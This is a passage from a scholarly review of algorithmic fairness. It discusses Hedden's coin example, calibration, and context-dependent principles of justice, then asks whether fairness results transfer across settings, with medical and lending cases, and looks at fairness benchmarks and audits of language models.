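Supporters reply that a practice can do serious harm without anyone intending it. A hospital can choose medical cost as its label, for example, without wanting Black patients to receive less care. The Daily Report notes that automated systems can repeat disparities in historical data and that employers often can't explain the systems' recommendations, which makes intent a poor test of whether a tool is fair. Supporters can also point out that the law has never required equal outcomes. An employer with a ratio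 of 0.50 can keep its tool if it is job-related and nobody can offer an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The pressure to discriminate is a real problem when an employer has already ranked people and can improve the ratio only by changing who is selected, as in New Haven. It is much weaker while developers are still choosing a label or inputs, when looking for a less unequal tool can also lead them to a more accurate one. Even then, the developer's reasons may matter. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could lawfully replace managers' ratings with measured output because output is a better guide to performance, but not in order to hire more people from group B.

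## Is any fairness criterion required in every setting?

So far, the right way to read a fairness result has changed from one setting to the next. A critic could reply that fairness itself doesn't change. Perhaps every institution owes people equal error rates, for example, and settings differ only in how much else is at stake. A hospital might tolerate a gap in error rates because more patients would die if it closed the gap, but the gap would still be unfair, and the hospital would need an excuse for it.

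A single example of a completely fair system that violates a criterion would show that fairness doesn't always require that criterion. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, claims to have an example that rules out almost all of the criteria as universal requirements.

### Coins and rooms

Suppose each person receives a coin at random. The coins have different chances of landing heads, and a label on each coin gives its true chance. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads.

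The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Hedden puts 12 people with 0.75 coins and 8 people with 0.125 coins in room A, and 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 people with 0.4 coins in room B. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
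|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and this predictor violates ten of them, including demographic parity, predictive parity and both conditions of equalized odds. The violations arise because room B's coins are harder to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain them, because the base rates are equal. The predictor satisfies only calibration within groups, since a label of 0.75 means a 75% chance of heads in either room.

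Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. This argument also counts against the view that only a criterion's weight varies, because if the predictor is perfectly fair, violating them isn't even a small unfairness that something else outweighs.

### What the case leaves out

One objection is that predictions about coins don't lead to decisions. Hedden replies that if a criterion matters only once somebody acts, the unfairness probably lies in the action rather than the prediction. We can also add consequences to the case by supposing that everyone with a prediction of heads pays a fine. Among people whose coins land tails, 30% in room A and 40% in room B pay it. But a person in room B with a 0.6 coin would also have paid in room A, so the room isn't the reason for the fine.

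Another objection is that the coins come from a fair lottery, whereas poverty and discrimination affect the risks that real models predict. Hedden therefore offers a second version that replaces the coins with real behaviour such as loan default. People may have the characteristics that predict default partly because of past injustice. If they are then randomly assigned to the two rooms, a calibrated predictor can still violate the other ten criteria without treating anyone worse because of their room.

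The rooms in this version still have no history, whereas race can affect where people live, how police treat them and what their records contain. Hedden accepts the difference but points out that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every case. We think this is correct, but it leaves narrower claims open. Equal false positive rates might be required between racial groups in a court that relies on arrest records, even though they aren't required between rooms of people with coins. So the argument is much stronger against universal criteria than against criteria that apply only in some settings.

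Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) propose one such narrower claim in *People are not coins*. A coin's label describes only that coin, but most predictions about a person come from other people's records. Viganò and colleagues compare a car insurer that sets a driver's premium from the driver's own history with one that also uses the records of similar drivers, such as people of the same age. They think using other people's records needs a justification because it fails to treat the driver as an individual. They suggest that this justification might succeed only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, and that equalized odds could be a way to ensure this, though they don't claim to have shown that it is.

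Hedden's second version seems to answer part of this objection. A model that predicts default would normally learn from other borrowers, yet it gives nobody grounds to complain about their room. The two insurers also differ less than they seem to, because an insurer usually has to study many drivers to learn that past accidents predict future ones.

### Is calibration the exception?

Hedden claims only that calibration may be necessary, for the intuitive reason that without it, a judge would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's group, as with COMPAS scores for women and men.

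Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, responds that everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not for others. Suppose an insurer gives the same 30% risk score to equal numbers of drivers in four categories:

| | Good credit | Bad credit | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers who have an accident | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Older drivers who have an accident | 30% | 30% | 30% |

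The score is calibrated by age, but it is too high for young drivers with good credit and too low for young drivers with bad credit. Calibration by age therefore can't show what the score means for a particular young driver. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Checking more groups doesn't solve it, because an auditor can always define a group that contains only the people a model got wrong. Hu concludes that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group.

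A rule that scores must always be calibrated is therefore incomplete until someone chooses the groups to compare. Hu discusses the philosopher Benjamin Eva's proposal to choose groups with social, political or historical significance. That seems sensible, but the significant groups can differ between a court in one country and an insurer in another, so even a universal calibration rule could lead to different audits.

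Eva also describes a score that is meant to be fair despite being miscalibrated. Accident risk is 3 in 80 for all young drivers, 2 in 80 for older drivers with good credit and 4 in 80 for older drivers with bad credit. The score depends only on credit, so it favours young drivers among people with good credit and older drivers among people with bad credit. Eva argues that these differences cancel out. Hu doubts that this would console an older driver with good credit, and notes that credit doesn't predict accidents among young drivers. We agree with Hu, so we don't think this case refutes calibration as a requirement of fairness.

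Calibration can also conflict with a rule against using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and all coins in room B have a 30% chance. The scores can be calibrated only if they use the room. Hedden would keep calibration and drop the rule against using the room. US law instead bars lenders from using race, even when this makes their scores less calibrated.

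Some philosophers doubt that calibration is required at all. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, and a score can satisfy both Spanning and equalized odds in nontrivial cases. If fairness required only Spanning, institutions would face less of a conflict.

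### Unequal error rates as evidence

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates don't measure fairness. Suppose, for example, that a teacher marks two sections of a course to the same standard. An essay that deserves to pass has a 20% chance of failing by mistake if it is borderline and a 2% chance if it is clearly good. If half of the deserving essays are borderline in one section and a tenth are borderline in the other, the teacher wrongly fails 11% of deserving essays in the first section and about 4% in the second. But the same essay would have the same chance of failing in either section, so a student has no reason to prefer one.

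Long applies the same reasoning to calibrated risk scores. A higher false positive rate in one group doesn't show that any member faced a higher risk of error because of their group. Miscalibrated scores are different, because using them amounts to holding groups to different thresholds.

This argument is more convincing for essays than for courts. Moving a student to another section doesn't change the essay. But a defendant who had belonged to a less heavily policed group might have had a shorter arrest record for the same behaviour, and so a lower score. The defendant therefore has a complaint about group membership, but it concerns the records, which equalising the false positive rates might not correct.

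In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) treats unequal error rates as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in themselves. Hellman also objects to using calibration as a measure of fairness, because calibration concerns what we should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we should act.

Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of false positive to false negative rates across groups. In the Broward County data, the tool's false positive rate was about 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants, but about half its false negative rate for white defendants. Hellman argues that a difference like this may mean that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice.

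The ratio can mislead, as Hellman acknowledges. In the coins case it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although nothing is wrong with the predictor. An auditor's suspicion should depend on the setting. A large difference in the ratio is more worrying in a court that uses arrests as its label than in a hospital that confirms every diagnosis with a reliable test.

Hedden also accepts that violating the ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness, so he and Hellman disagree fairly little in practice. Neither thinks an institution should equalise error rates automatically. Hellman prefers to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide how much weight to give other information. For example, housing instability might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants.

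### Different principles for different goods

If no error rate has to be equal everywhere, something about the setting must determine which comparison matters. Political philosopher Michael Walzer's influential 1983 book *Spheres of Justice* argues that different goods should be distributed by different principles, so it is unjust for success in one sphere, such as making money, to bring control of goods in another, such as public office. On this kind of view, medical care should go to people who need it, jobs to people who merit them and punishment to people who deserve it. In a 2018 paper on political philosophy and machine learning, Reuben Binns used Walzer's idea to suggest that a fairness measure suited to one sphere may not suit another.

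*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) starts from Aristotle's principle that we should treat equals equally and unequals unequally. Two people might seem to deserve equal shares of a cake, but that could change if one of them is starving, or if the cake is a reward for work and one of them did twice as much. The principle applies in every setting, but it gives little guidance until someone decides what makes people equal for a particular task.

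Bothmann and colleagues write fair treatment as *t* = *s*(*w*), where *w* measures whatever is relevant to the task, *t* is how the institution treats the person and *s* is the rule connecting them. People with the same *w* must receive the same treatment, and *t* can't rise over some values of *w* and fall over others. Society has to decide what *w* measures, which rule to use and whether to correct for the effects of characteristics such as race.

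| Decision | Possible principle | Comparison it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Extra medical care | Need | Do equally ill people in each group receive care? |
| Job | Merit | Do equally able people in each group get interviews? |
| Punishment | Desert | Do people who committed similar offences receive similar sentences? |
| Loan | Disputed (ability to repay, or need for credit) | Depends on the principle |

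A person can't deserve punishment for an offence they haven't committed, so even a perfectly calibrated risk score is a poor basis for deciding how much punishment someone deserves. Pretrial detention, by contrast, is partly meant to prevent harm, so risk is at least relevant there.

Selbst and colleagues go further and argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and not of the technical tools within them. They note that it is illegal for an employer to fire someone because of their race but may be legal to fire the same person for another reason. Statistics about outcomes can miss this difference because the person is fired either way. Narayanan (*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, 2025) also doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal much about what happens to people.

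We think this is a good reason to study the whole system, but not to stop measuring individual tools. Researchers compared a hospital algorithm's scores with patients' health and discovered that the algorithm was passing over sick Black patients.

A weakness of the contextual view is that people can use it to excuse almost any result. A bank accused of unequal approval rates could say that it lends based on ability to repay. If critics then found that its loans often end in default, the bank could say that it is widening access to credit. People also disagree about which principle applies, such as whether a university place should reward past work or give an opportunity to people who haven't had many.

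An institution can reduce this problem by stating its principle, and what result would count as a failure, before it sees the results. The hospital programme was meant to serve patients with complex needs, so passing over sicker Black patients was a failure by its own standard. The contextual view can therefore support firm criticism, provided the institution can't change its principle afterwards.

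### What people judge to be fair

Researchers have also asked the public, and the answers vary with the setting and the question.

- **Lending.** In a study from 2019, Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked people online how to divide money between two loan applicants with different repayment rates. Participants tended to favour dividing it in proportion to those rates.
- **Bail.** Harrison, Hanson and colleagues reported in 2020 on 502 online workers who compared pairs of bail models. They preferred equal false positive rates across racial groups to equal accuracy, but there was no overwhelming preference in any comparison.
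- **Criminal risk and medicine.** Srivastava, Heidari and Krause found in 2019 that demographic parity best matched participants' choices, both for predictions of reoffending and for predictions of skin cancer.
- **Hiring.** In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people thought hiring decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them than when a manager did. They saw little difference for work scheduling.

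A more recent study is about gaps that may have an innocent explanation. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked people to imagine a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Participants saw how accurate a model was when researchers trained it on each group separately, and sometimes how much data each group had. They then rated the fairness of three final models from 1 to 7. If the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, the choices were:

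| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Original difference kept | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred final models that were equally accurate too. When the separate models' accuracy differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the model that kept the difference. Its lead was clear over the model that equalised accuracy at the average of the two levels, but less certain over the one that equalised it at the higher level.

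This result is surprising because equalizing accuracy at the higher level would help one group without hurting the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracies as a reference point. Some participants may also have doubted that the better model was achievable.

Participants' preferences seemed to depend on what they believed caused the gap. When the group with more training data also had higher accuracy, participants showed no significant preference between the models. When that group had lower accuracy, participants more often favoured keeping the gap, perhaps because a shortage of data couldn't explain it.

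The study by Tong and colleagues is weak evidence about what patients would accept. Of the 380 people who began the survey, the researchers kept 85 who finished it and passed their checks. They recruited mainly through a university and data science groups, and the average age was 30. The survey also labeled the groups "Race A" and "Race B", which removed the history that might make someone suspicious of a real racial gap.

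Surveys can show which explanations people find persuasive and whether they are likely to trust a system, but not whether a popular rule is fair, since a majority may be mistaken about the cause of a gap or indifferent to the minority it harms. These studies also don't establish that fairness judgements differ between lending, bail and medicine, because they used different participants and questions. Researchers could test this better by showing everyone the same table of counts, telling some people that it comes from a court and others that it comes from a bank or a hospital, and asking which group in the table has the stronger complaint.

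## Which fairness results hold in a new setting?

Theorems carry over best, because they hold wherever their assumptions do. Corrections sometimes work in more than one setting. Separate cutoffs for each group reduced recall gaps in Johnson County, San Jose and El Salvador, although all of those programmes had a fixed number of places. Measured gaps rarely keep their size or meaning. The racial gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported describes one score in one Florida county. A hospital might use it to decide what to check, but not to predict the result.

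### The portability trap

Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of reusing a solution designed for one social context in another, where it may mislead or do harm. They trace the mistake partly to programmers' training, which teaches them to value reusable code. Machine learning encourages this habit by grouping problems by type of prediction. Whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will be a bad employee are all classification problems, so the same software can predict all three. Many fairness researchers have kept the habit, fixing one definition of fairness and then building a method that imposes it on any model.

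A court can fall into the trap by adopting a tool from another court. Selbst and colleagues note that local concerns about fairness may differ enough between jurisdictions that a system doesn't transfer well. Suppose two courts have identical defendants and use the tool from the running table. One court detains the people it flags, while the other pays for their transport to hearings. Every count is the same in both courts, but group A is worse off in the first and group B is worse off in the second.

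Transfer learning and domain adaptation, which are statistical methods for moving a model between populations, would miss this difference. They treat a change of setting as a change in how often each combination of inputs and labels occurs, and those frequencies don't change in this example. Selbst and colleagues therefore think these methods provide only limited portability. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) also lists the difficulty of moving solutions between settings as one of eight limits that technical work alone can't remove.

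We think this is right about whole systems and about the conclusions people draw from a result. But if a tool is used for the same purpose on a different population, the statistical methods can help show which of the old numbers are still roughly correct.

### What has to stay the same

Which numbers survive depends on what has changed.

| What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Only the size of each group | Every rate measured within a group |
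| Only the base rates, while people with the outcome have the same inputs as before, and so do people without it | False positive and false negative rates |
| Only the link between inputs and outcome | The share of each group flagged |
| All of these | Nothing for certain |

The first row is the easiest case. If group A grows from half of the population to 80%, the tool in the running table flags 54% of everyone instead of 45%, but it still flags 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) prove in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that the overall share flagged is the same for every mix of groups only if the tool satisfies demographic parity. They use this result to train models whose guarantees hold for any mix, as long as the people within each group don't change.

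### When only the base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case in the second row. They prove that equalized odds persists, while demographic parity and predictive parity can change. Equalized odds persists because a false positive rate counts only people without the outcome. If those people have the same inputs as before, the tool flags the same share of them, however many there are.

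Suppose group A's base rate in the running table falls from 50% to 20%.

| Group A | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 360 | 144 |
| False positives | 240 | 384 |
| False positive rate | 48% | 48% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 53% |
| Precision | 60% | 27% |

If nothing changes in group B, its precision stays at 60%. The tool used to satisfy predictive parity, but precision now differs between the groups by 33 percentage points. The gap between the shares flagged in each group narrows from 30 points to 23, although nobody has changed the tool.

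With *p* for the base rate and TPR for the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate, the two formulas behind the drift are

share flagged = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

precision = *p* × TPR / share flagged.

By the first formula, a 10-point fall in the base rate lowers the flagged share by 10% of the difference between TPR and FPR, which is 2.4 points in group A and 4.3 points in group B. Even equal changes in base rates can therefore change the gap between the groups' flagged shares. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful tool can satisfy demographic parity both before and after base rates change only if the changes offset each other exactly.

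They also say that demographic parity still holds if every group's base rate changes by the same proportion, but this isn't generally true. Suppose one group has a base rate of 50%, a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%, while another has 25%, 70% and 30%. The tool flags 40% of each group. If both base rates halve and the TPRs and FPRs stay the same, it flags 30% of the first group and 35% of the second.

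An institution can sometimes detect the change before it has any new labels. If the tool now flags 52.8% of group A, solving 0.528 = 0.72*p* + 0.48(1 − *p*) gives a base rate of 20%. The institution can then correct each person's score. For example, a calibrated score of 70% under the old base rate becomes about 37% under the new one. It can also choose new thresholds that restore demographic parity.

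Asiaee and Aryan tested this on simulated data in which two groups swapped base rates of 30% and 50%. Their method cut the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0, but it raised the gap in equalized odds, the criterion that had carried over, from about 3 points to 15. Resetting the thresholds without correcting the scores did nearly as well on demographic parity, with a gap of 2.3 points. The tests confirm the algebra, but the researchers built the changes in the data to satisfy their assumption, so the results don't show how often real changes satisfy it.

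The assumption may hold at one hospital over time. In Asiaee and Aryan's example, a disease becomes more common in one group between 2019 and 2023 because of environmental factors. If the disease still causes the same symptoms, the old error rates should still apply. They might change if doctors have started to catch the disease earlier, because milder cases could be harder for the tool to detect. A lender might have a similar problem in a recession, when people with good credit histories lose their jobs and default.

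The assumption that the inputs stay the same can't hold between lending and medicine, because a credit model uses debts and payment records, while a diagnostic model uses symptoms and blood tests. Equal error rates in a credit model are therefore not evidence that a diagnostic model will have them too.

Whether a fairness result holds after base rates change also depends on why they changed. Asiaee and Aryan give reoffending as a possible application, but recorded reoffending can fall only because police make fewer arrests. Suppose group A's recorded rate falls from 50% to 20% for this reason. People's behavior hasn't changed, so the tool still flags 60% of them. But 300 people who would once have been rearrested now count as not rearrested, and the tool flags 216 of them. The false positive rate rises from 48% to 57%. This is the third row of the table on what has to stay the same, where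 demographic parity would persist and equalized odds could fail. An analyst who saw only the lower arrest rate couldn't tell which row applied.

### Two failures in medicine

Real changes of setting often affect everything at once. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied two models whose fairness did not carry over to a new setting.

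One model, trained on cases from 17 sites in two US states, identified skin conditions from photographs. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On new cases from the same sites, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it was 12.86 points.

The researchers then compared the two sets of patients one step at a time to find the cause, and found that none of the conditions for a guarantee held. The Colombian patients were older. Among people of the same age and sex, some skin conditions were more common in one dataset than in the other. The images also differed between the datasets for similar patients with the same condition. For one common diagnosis in women over 65, for example, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

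The other model predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in a Boston hospital's general units and tested it on patients in the same hospital's heart units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places. An auditor who compared only the size of the gap would have missed that the model performed relatively badly for people aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the heart units.

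They also tried to correct the age gap by adjusting the predictions to satisfy equalized odds in the general units.

| | General units | Heart units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap before correction | 7 points | 7 points |
| Accuracy gap after correction | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized odds gap after correction | Almost zero | 16 points (5 before) |

The correction nearly removed the problem where the researchers had fitted it but made it worse elsewhere in the same building. A correction for demographic parity didn't help in the heart units either. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the reason for a patient's admission, which the model couldn't see, influenced nearly everything else in the data.

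Two cases can't show how often such failures happen, and the researchers describe their models of cause and effect as purely illustrative. Their tests also need a reasonable number of patients from the new setting, because finding no change in a small sample would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

### Refitting one correction on eight datasets

Schrouff and colleagues moved a finished correction to new patients. Narla instead refitted one method, separate thresholds for each group, in each of eight evaluations, which is an easier test. These are the demographic parity gaps for one type of model, measured between the groups flagged most and least often:

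| Predicted outcome | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Income | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Passing the bar exam | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Passing the bar exam (second version) | 34.2 | 1.4 |
| School maths results | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Use of healthcare | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Default on a consumer loan | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Default on an agricultural loan | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Narla tested two or three models in each evaluation. Across these models, the method narrowed 9 of the 14 gaps above 20 points and widened 3 of the 4 gaps below 5 points. If the duplicated bar exam data is counted only once, the method narrowed 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 large gaps, depending on which version is kept.

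Most of the failures with large gaps were due to very small groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so the treatment of one person could determine the size of the gap. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, the COMPAS gap in the table fell from 36.1 points to 20.0, and the income gap fell from 30.2 to 7.8. By this measure, the method worked in 13 of the 14 cases.

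The remaining failure involved a model of school maths results that had memorised its training data. Narla had chosen the thresholds using the students in that data, for whom the model's predictions were perfect, so the thresholds worked badly for new students. The gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. When the thresholds were chosen using students the model hadn't seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

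The "3 of 4" figure is weaker evidence than it appears that the method harms systems that are already nearly fair. Two of the three failures come from the agricultural loans, where the groups are types of business, such as partnerships and corporations. In the third, the gap rose from 1.8 points to 1.9. A lender with a small gap has good reason to test before applying the method, but these cases don't establish a general rule.

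The successes are also less surprising than they look, because a method that chooses thresholds to equalise the share flagged should do so wherever new cases resemble the old ones, whatever the subject. Equal rates don't necessarily make people better off. Before the correction, the consumer loan model in the table flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%. A lender that refused everyone flagged would turn away far more poor borrowers than before. Part of the increase comes from a change in what the thresholds were chosen to optimise, and Narla did not separate this from the effect of the fairness rule.

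The loss of accuracy didn't carry over even between models trained on the same data. In one of the bar exam evaluations, two models reduced the gap by almost the same amount, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and the other lost 16.

### Fairness benchmarks for language models

A credit model does one job, but a company can use the same language model to screen résumés, answer medical questions and assess loan applications. Researchers often test such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. For example, a question in BBQ, a widely used benchmark, describes two people arriving at a lawyer's office, one of them in a wheelchair, and asks who couldn't understand the discussion. If the text doesn't say, the model should answer that there isn't enough information.

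A high score on a fairness benchmark may show only that a model treats every group alike. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded equal treatment in every case. But some tasks require a model to recognise differences between groups. For example, if a shop bans its staff from wearing headwear, US law may require it to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

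Wang and colleagues wrote eight new benchmarks with 16,000 questions. The groups should be treated differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions where there is a real difference, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 questions where there is none. Its "difference awareness" is 600/1,000, or 60%, and its "contextual awareness" is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. A model that always answered "no difference" would have a difference awareness of zero.

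The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on the older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually reduced difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might say that neither sex was after being told to avoid bias.

Four of the new benchmarks test facts, while the other four depend on contested values, including support for affirmative action. A low score on the second four could mean that a model reflects different values. Scores also depend on the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models may default to equal treatment because it is simpler, even when they can identify a relevant difference. Results improved on four benchmarks across ten models when researchers asked the models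 to identify any relevant difference before deciding.

### From benchmark scores to decisions

A model can associate a group with a stereotype without using the stereotype in a decision. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this with elite and common Chilean surnames. When forced to guess a person's schooling from a surname alone, seven of eight models gave elite surnames a clearly higher chance of high status than common ones. Abdullah X then gave the models matching applications for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, changing only the name. For five models, the effect of an elite surname was too small to matter by a standard set in advance. The other three results were less certain, but none showed a large advantage.

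The model with the strongest association, Gemini 3.6 Flash, gave elite surnames a 62-percentage-point higher chance of high status, but the surnames had almost no effect on its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was only 0.20, although eight models are too few to measure it precisely. The applications also contained clear evidence of merit, and a surname might matter more in applications with little other information.

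Other evidence is mixed. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared short tests of gender stereotypes with three realistic writing tasks, including bedtime stories. Of seven models, the one that was least biased on the short tests was also least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. But *Bias after Prompting* (2025) finds that biases from a model's original training can persist when people prompt it to do a task. It attributes some of the disagreement between earlier studies to the different measures they used for the original model and the prompted one. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) also describes earlier research as divided, with some studies of prompting and summarisation finding stronger links.

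Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, compared eight models on twelve tests, including BBQ. These are some of the scores for the five larger models, where 1 is the fairest:

| Model | BBQ | Hiring | Medical questions | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
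| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

GPT-4.1 came second on BBQ but last of the five larger models on the medical questions and on mental health. Mekky and colleagues conclude that bias doesn't transfer predictably between uses, and their scores partly support this. Across all eight models, BBQ scores correlate at about 0.9 with the hiring scores and 0.8 with the medical scores, but only 0.1 with the mental health scores. Much of the agreement comes from three small models that did badly on BBQ and on most of the other tests in the table. Among the five larger models, the correlations with hiring and medicine fall to between 0.3 and 0.4. BBQ may therefore help a buyer reject a very weak model, but it is a poor way to choose between good ones.

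GPT-4.1 falls from second place to fifth of eight in the paper's overall ranking because that ranking includes tests other than BBQ. The paper attributes the fall to giving more weight to serious harms, but the "unweighted" scores it uses for comparison match the BBQ scores, not the average of the twelve tests. The weights make little difference, since a plain average of all twelve also puts GPT-4.1 fifth.

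Scores can also differ between fields because the questions differ. In *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images, the average score for sound answers was 82% in hiring, 60% in law and 57% in healthcare. The legal and medical questions more often used images that didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was to decline to answer. The lower scores therefore don't show that models were more biased in those fields.

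### Tests within hiring and medicine

Even a test designed for hiring may not predict how a model behaves in a real hiring process. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple résumé tests in which instructions against bias seemed to work. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

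One correction did carry over from artificial scenarios to realistic résumé tests. Karvonen and Marks used the artificial scenarios to find the patterns of internal activity that represented race and gender in several models, then set those patterns to a neutral midpoint. In the résumé tests, the remaining differences were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. This is encouraging, but both settings involved English-language decisions about people. The result doesn't show that the same edit would be safe in medicine, where sex can be relevant to a diagnosis.

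*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between model generations and depended on the prompt. An audit of one version may therefore be weak evidence about its replacement.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models profiles that were identical except for the names and asked for decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. The only consistent effect was in hiring, where white men's names received the lowest scores. The effect was small, at most about a third of the usual variation between repeated runs.

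An earlier draft of that study suggested substantial bias because the range of scores across six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeated runs. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the range of two, so chance alone could explain nearly all of that ratio. Any benchmark that makes this comparison will exaggerate bias, and the exaggeration grows with the number of groups.

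The lack of a consistent effect in triage doesn't show that language models are fair in medical use. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a much larger study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 32 versions each of 1,000 emergency cases. The models' recommendations differed by race, income, housing and sexual or gender identity without medical justification. Scoring only the final recommendation can miss other problems. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model may give two patients the same recommendation but add an assumption about one of them, such as that the patient won't take their medication, which could lead a doctor to treat that patient differently.

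## How should a practitioner reuse a fairness result from another setting?

Suppose a lender trains a model to predict default, using a method that penalises gaps in false positive rates between two racial groups. The finished model doesn't take race as an input, and its false positive rate is 10% in both groups. A software company offers the same method to a hospital that wants to predict which patients will need an emergency admission within a year, so that nurses can call them and arrange care. The company cites the lender's result as evidence that the outreach programme will be fair.

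Fairness results often fail to transfer, so the hospital first tries the method on old records of 4,000 patients from before any outreach began. It selects the 500 patients with the highest scores because that is how many its nurses can take on.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Admitted, and the model selected them | 240 | 90 |
| Admitted, but the model missed them | 160 | 110 |
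| Not admitted, but the model selected them | 80 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |

The false positive rates are equal here too, so the method has done what the company promised. The hospital still has to decide whether it should want equal false positive rates.

### Walking through a fairness tree

*Aequitas* also presents a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a fairness metric. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) reproduces the tree and explains each branch.

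The auditor first chooses whether to focus on representation (who gets selected) or errors. An auditor who chooses representation then picks either demographic parity or selecting equal numbers from each group, whatever the groups' sizes. For the hospital, equal shares look wrong if group A really has twice as many emergencies, but reasonable if the records understate group B's need. The answer therefore depends on the quality of the label, which the auditor considers only at the next branch.

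For demographic parity, the handbook gives the right formula, the share of a group that the model flags, but calls it "Positive Predictive Value", which normally means precision. In the running table, the tool flags group A twice as often as group B, but precision is equal. An auditor who used software to compute positive predictive value would therefore find no gap between the groups.

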